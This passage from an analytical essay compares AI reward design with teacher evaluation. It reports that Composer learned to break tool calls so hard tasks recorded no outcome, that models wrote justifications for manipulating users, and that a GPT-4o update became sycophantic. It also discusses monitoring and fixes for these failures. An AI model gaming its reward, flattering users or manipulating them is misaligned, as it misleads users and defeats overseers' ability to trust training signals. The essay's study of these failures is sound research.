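On the second turn alone, the assistant that damaged the project looks four times as good, because it is repairing its own damage. Over the whole conversation the two are equal:

(50 − 60) + (70 − 50) = 70 − 60

The middle rating cancels out, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering it. The only baseline left is the 60, which the company measured before the assistant did anything.

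The early loss helps the model only if the score doesn't count it. The company might have no rating for the first turn because the user didn't react, or it might count improvements but ignore declines. If the first response also shares credit for later rewards, as is common in training, causing damage and repairing it earns 20 points, while steady progress earns 10 (or only 5 if the first turn has no rating). The same can happen across conversations if each one starts with a new baseline and nobody counts the damage left by the last. Neither of the exploits that Jackson and colleagues describe took this form, so this weakness is predictable but not yet observed in Composer.

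Crediting the whole conversation would also reduce Composer's incentive to ask needless questions. Suppose the developer answers the question and Composer then makes the edit. If the answer raises its chance of success from 30% to 60%, the expected reward rises from −0.4 to +0.2, and that gain is due to the question. The expected reward stays at −0.4 if the answer doesn't help. The company still has to decide how to count conversations in which developers give up when they see the question, because discarding them would recreate the original problem.

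Whole-conversation credit is noisier. If chance events typically move the project's rating by 5 points per turn, they will move it by about 16 points over ten turns. Whole-conversation credit also makes it hard to tell which response deserved the credit. Cursor notes that one call to a non-existent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward.

Rewarding separate steps gives more precise feedback but can steer the model away from the result. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student project by Wheeler and Lofwall, trained a small program to decide what a coding model should do next, such as running tests or stopping. When rewarded for intermediate steps, the program solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. It also ran tests far more often than a version whose reward took costs into account (31% of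 actions against 8%) and took almost three times as many steps.

Composer 2.5's training combines a reward for the whole session with corrections at particular points. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainer inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, records how the hint changes the model's word probabilities, and then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This corrects the mistake without giving the model a new score to raise, but someone has to recognise the mistake first.

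*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, used at Tencent, that waits until a developer has finished with a piece of code, then trains the model to produce the developer's final version. Because the system doesn't score the model's suggestions, an evasive response gains nothing. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that the final code is right, so if a developer overlooks a bug, the model learns to write it.

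### How this differs from gaming by people

Models can change far faster than people. A teacher in Washington received one rating a year, whereas Cursor can update Composer nearly five times a day. An exploit could therefore develop between weekly reviews, and reviewers who look only at the reward could miss it because the reward will be rising.

An exploit also spreads further in a released model than in a school system. Each case of cheating in Chicago required someone in that school to alter the answers, but a model that has learned to break tool calls on hard tasks can do so for every customer, because all users share the same weights. Shared weights also make repair easier. Atlanta's investigators had to identify 178 educators, whereas Cursor could correct every copy of Composer by changing the reward and releasing a new version.

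A model can exploit an outcome reward without intending to. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid a negative reward, but the missing-outcome calculation works even if the model has no information about the reward, as long as it occasionally produces a broken call by accident. Williams and colleagues found that their models wrote reasons for manipulating users, usually that it was for the user's own good. They decline to infer intent from this because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

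Threats of dismissal or prosecution can deter a person who knows that cheating is wrong, but to stop a model from cheating, the trainer has to find the response that is rewarded too highly and change its reward. Complete logs make this easier than catching a teacher who changes students' answers. For example, a company could track the share of cases with no recorded outcome, separately for easy and hard tasks. If that share rose from 1% to 10% on hard tasks but stayed at 1% on easy ones, the engineers should look for an exploit before believing any rise in the success rate.

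## Whether early outcomes track lasting value

A company can randomly assign users to two releases, collect millions of outcomes and still choose the worse release if the outcome it counts isn't what users need in the long run. This problem is separate from forecast bias, which concerns whether a score correctly predicts the outcome it measures. Some of the best evidence on whether early outcomes track lasting value comes from schools, because researchers can link children's test scores to their later education, earnings and arrests.

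### Test-score gains fade quickly

*The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning Gains* estimates how much of a teacher's effect on reading and maths scores remains a year later. In most cases about a fifth remained, and the estimates ruled out more than a third. At a fifth, if a teacher raises a class's scores by 0.10 standard deviations this year, the same pupils will be about 0.02 standard deviations ahead next year.

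Gordon and colleagues estimated that refusing tenure to the weakest teachers would produce a 14-point gain, assuming that each year's 1.2 points would last. Fade-out makes the gain much smaller. If four-fifths of each year's gain disappears after a year and the rest lasts, students finish school with 1.2 points from the final year and 0.24 from each of the 11 earlier years, or about 3.8 points in total. If four-fifths of what remains disappears every year, the total is 1.5 points.

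Fade-out can occur even when the original score was unbiased. The teacher may have caused the gain, after which pupils forgot the material or moved on to a test of something else. The teaching may still have had lasting value, since a pupil who forgets how to divide fractions may keep the habit of doing homework.

One response is to score teachers by their pupils' later test results instead of those at the end of the year, as *Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2021) does. Pupils whose teachers did well on this measure had substantially better long-term outcomes. In simulations, policies that used it were twice as effective as policies that used ordinary value-added scores. But a district has to wait at least another year for each score, and by then other teachers have also influenced the results.

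### College and earnings

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty and colleagues linked New York City's school records to tax records. They estimated that a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of being in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, and the pupil's earnings at age 28 by about $350 a year (95% range roughly $170 to $530). These effects are small for each pupil, but replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% would raise a class's total lifetime earnings by about $250,000.

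Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina, using high-school outcomes because he had no data on earnings. He got similar results at first, including a rise of 0.60 percentage points in the share of pupils planning to go to college. But he doubted that a baseline built to predict test scores would also work for college outcomes. Family income strongly influences whether a child goes to college, but it has much less effect on how far the child's test scores rise in a year. In North Carolina, schools whose teachers had higher value-added scores also had fewer poor pupils, so more of their pupils might have gone to college regardless of who taught them.

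When Rothstein adjusted more fully for the pupils each teacher had, the estimated long-run effects fell by 14 to 45%. He then used staff changes, as in the dispute over forecast bias, and adjusted for changes in pupils' earlier scores, which cut the estimates by about 33 to 80%. The effect on plans to attend any college fell from 0.61 to 0.41 points, and the effect on plans to attend a four-year college from 0.45 to 0.09. None of the adjusted estimates was significantly different from zero.

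In their reply to Rothstein, Chetty and colleagues again objected that he used the same data twice, so his adjustment can remove some of the teachers' real effect. They also argued that his sample was too small. The estimate of 0.41 has a margin of error of about 0.47, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.88, which is above the New York estimate. They added that even effects 30% smaller than the originals would imply very large gains from better teachers.

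Rothstein's results are therefore weak evidence against a long-run effect, and two other studies suggest that there is one. *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2021) uses records of more than 1.7 million North Carolina pupils and finds an effect on college attendance very close to Chetty and colleagues'. Adding parents' education and older test scores to the baseline barely changes its estimates. *Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added* (Lavy and Megalokonomou, 2024) studies high schools that assign teachers to classes at random, and finds that teachers' effects on test scores are highly correlated with their effects on pupils' university outcomes. Test-based scores probably predict which teachers will help pupils get to college, but the dollar estimates are much less certain because they depend on the disputed baseline.

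### Teachers who improve behaviour

A score can predict long-run success and still leave out most of a teacher's contribution. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson tested this with records of about 574,000 ninth graders in North Carolina. He combined their grades, absences, suspensions and progress to tenth grade into a behaviour index, and calculated each teacher's value-added on it the same way as for test scores.

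Teachers' value-added for test scores and their value-added for behaviour had a correlation of only 0.22. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased pupils' chance of graduating from high school by 0.12 percentage points, while a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour increased it by 1.47 points. Teachers set grades and report misconduct, so a lenient teacher could appear to improve behaviour. But Jackson found the same pattern when he used pupils' grades in tenth grade, which the ninth-grade teacher could not inflate.

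*The Full Measure of a Teacher* (Jackson, 2019) reports that 93% of the teachers in the top 10% for their effect on graduation were also in the top 10% for behaviour, but only 20% were in the top 10% for test scores. However, Jackson seems to have ranked teachers by their predicted effect on graduation, and the prediction gives behaviour about twelve times as much weight as test scores. Two bell-curve scores with a correlation of 0.22, combined using those weights, would produce similar overlaps of about 94% and 21%. The comparison therefore adds little to the original estimates, and it doesn't show that a behaviour score would find 93% of the teachers with the largest actual effects on graduation.

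Early measures can be poor predictors of teachers' lasting effects, as Rose and colleagues found for arrests. Teachers who raised test scores had almost no effect on whether their pupils were arrested between the ages of 16 and 21. A teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour reduced arrests, convictions and similar outcomes by 2 to 4%. But all the early measures together, including test scores, behaviour and study habits, explained at most 4% of the variance in teachers' effects on arrests, so even the best combination of them would have a correlation of no more than 0.2 with those effects.

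Teachers' effects on behaviour do not always predict later outcomes better than their effects on test scores. Lavy and Megalokonomou found no correlation between teachers' effects on behaviour and their effects on university outcomes. Jackson looked mainly at high-school graduation, and the two results may differ because teachers affect these outcomes for different pupils. A pupil who might drop out may need better attendance more than a higher algebra score, but a university applicant may need the higher score.

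Data on about 8,000 Massachusetts teachers support this explanation. Backes, Cowan and colleagues reported in Kappan in 2025 that teachers who raised test scores made their pupils more likely to attend a selective college, while those who improved attendance, grades and behaviour made pupils more likely to attend college at all. The effect on selective college attendance was strongest among high-achieving pupils. Lower-achieving pupils gained most from teachers who improved the other outcomes. A district that wants one score for lasting value has to decide which of these outcomes matters more.

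### Combining several measures

Using more than one early outcome usually helps. Petek and Pope (2023), in *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, simulated removing teachers with low scores. When teachers were scored on both test results and other measures, such as behaviour, the gains in most long-term outcomes were over 50% larger than when they were scored on test results alone.

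The Measures of Effective Teaching project combined test-score gains, lesson observations and pupil surveys into a score for each teacher. Its final report, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), found that the score best predicted pupils' gains on the state test when most of the weight was on the teacher's past gains on that test. Spreading the weight more evenly made the score steadier from year to year and slightly better at predicting results on more demanding tests, but worse at predicting state test gains. The project favoured giving test gains between a third and a half of the weight.

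That recommendation is a compromise between goals, so it rests on judgment as well as data. The project also followed pupils too briefly to show which weights best predict adult outcomes.

Some of the added measures are also easier to manipulate than test scores. *Teaching that goes beyond the test?* (2023), a research review by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), points out that districts check tests for suspicious answers and control who handles the papers, but teachers enter their own attendance records and grades. Jackson likewise advises against using such measures directly to evaluate teachers. One remedy is to score a teacher by her pupils' attendance and grades the following year, when other teachers record them. NCTQ warns that teachers may think this unfair, because they have little control over what happens that year.

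### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the same gap between early and lasting value in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

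Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, while users' reactions score it 0.3 higher. If users' reactions make up 25% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075 points. If they make up 50%, flattery gains 0.05 points. Two changes that each shift 25% of the weight towards pleasing users would therefore pass separate tests, but together they would reward flattery over candour. OpenAI has not published figures like these, or shown how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up reward.

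Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts and released the model.

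OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI also learned that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where an answer that merely pleases the user is more dangerous.

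To prevent this failure, the company needed to measure a different outcome, such as whether people still thought the advice was good after acting on it. Better randomisation or a larger A/B test would not have been enough, because the test would still have measured users' immediate reactions.

The case also supports judging outputs directly, not only by their results, because expert testers noticed a problem that didn't show up in the measurements. But it is only one case, and their warning was vague. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how many good releases a company would delay if it acted on every such doubt.

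### More code, but not more downloads

In programming, an early gain can shrink before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% and 30% increases came from the same developers, each release would have taken about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

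Some of this extra activity, such as writing tests or repairing old code, may have been useful without producing a release. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to try new software. If every developer released a third more programs of the same quality, users might divide the same number of downloads among more programs. Still, a company that counted only coding activity would greatly overestimate how much more software people were using.

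*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. It found that pull requests per developer did double, and that the share later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that most of the extra changes were bad enough for someone to undo.

But the number of pull requests was close to what management had asked for, and developers can raise it by splitting one change into two. Also, if the share of changes reverted stays at 2% while a developer goes from 100 requests to 200, the number of reverted changes doubles from two to four. And people revert a change only after noticing a problem, which is less likely if reviewers can't keep up.

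The same caution applies to Cursor's measure of edits that stay in the codebase. It comes later than a developer's first click, but well before anyone knows whether the finished program is useful.

### Predicting the late outcome

Companies can't wait a year to judge every release. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, proposes combining several early outcomes to predict the long-term one, so that no single early outcome is treated as the goal.

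The analyst needs two sets of data. The first contains older cases whose early and late outcomes are known, and she uses it to estimate how the early outcomes predict the late one. The second comes from a new experiment that has only early outcomes so far. She predicts the late outcome for every case in the experiment and averages the predictions for each of the two groups. The difference between the averages is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

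Suppose the coding company wants to know what share of edits will still work, without repairs, after a year. In its old records, 80% of edits that developers kept for a week and that passed all the project's tests still worked a year later, compared with 50% of kept edits that failed some tests and none of the edits that developers deleted. The company then runs an A/B test of two releases.

| | Release A | Release B |
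|---|---|---|
| Kept and passed all tests | 50% | 60% |
| Kept but failed some tests | 20% | 14% |
| Deleted within a week | 30% | 26% |
| Predicted to work after a year | 50% | 55% |

B's keep rate is 4 points higher (74% against 70%), and the index predicts a 5-point advantage after a year.

Besides random assignment, the method requires the relationship between early and late outcomes to be the same in the experiment as in the older data. The early outcomes must also capture every way the release affects the late outcome, so if two edits have the same early outcomes, knowing which release wrote them should not help predict whether they will last.

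Suppose B passes more tests partly by hiding error messages, and only 65% of its edits that pass all the tests still work a year later, instead of 80%. Its true rate is 0.6 × 65 + 0.14 × 50, or 46%, 4 points below A's. The index showed a 5-point gain because it didn't measure hidden errors. Data from more users would not correct this, but an early measure of hidden errors might.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Using employment in the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out later events that the early outcomes don't predict, such as a factory closing in year seven. The result is encouraging, but early employment is unusually closely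 related to later employment, much more so than a user's thumbs-up is to whether the advice helped.

Research on teachers shows why several early outcomes are better than one. An index based only on test scores would miss teachers who help pupils graduate by improving their attendance. Adding measures of behaviour, such as attendance, would capture that effect, but Rose and colleagues' results for arrests suggest that teachers also affect pupils' later lives in many ways that neither kind of measure captures.

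Training a model on the index makes the assumption less likely to hold. The older data come from releases that weren't trained to raise the index, whereas training on it reinforces any change that raises it, including changes that do nothing for the late outcome. A company could test the assumption by following a random sample of edits for the full year and comparing the late outcomes with the index's predictions. If the predictions became less accurate for newer releases, the company should re-estimate the index or add new early outcomes.

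### Asking people after they see the consequences

Another approach is to change when people rate the advice. A person who rates it immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the model can raise the rating by making that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried showing raters the likely consequences of the advice before they rated it.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a laptop has a feature she needs, and the assistant doesn't know. She rates the answer 0.9 out of 1 if it says yes and 0.6 if it admits that it doesn't know. Training on these ratings rewards the unfounded assurance. But suppose only half of such laptops have the feature, and customers who find it missing change their rating to 0. Saying yes then averages 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for admitting ignorance.

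Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate them. They tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied at first but made the advice less useful to them. Training on ratings given after the simulated consequences produced advice that served users better, both in simulations and in a study with human participants. These models also did better on tests of truthfulness that were separate from the tasks they had trained on.

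These tasks suit the method because the relevant consequence comes soon and is easy to recognise. A customer finds out whether the laptop has the feature as soon as she uses it. But someone a chatbot encourages to quit a job may never learn how things would have gone otherwise, and may still approve of the advice because it was flattering. A simulation can also leave out the consequence that matters. One that ends when the developer's program first runs will miss a security flaw that someone exploits a year later.
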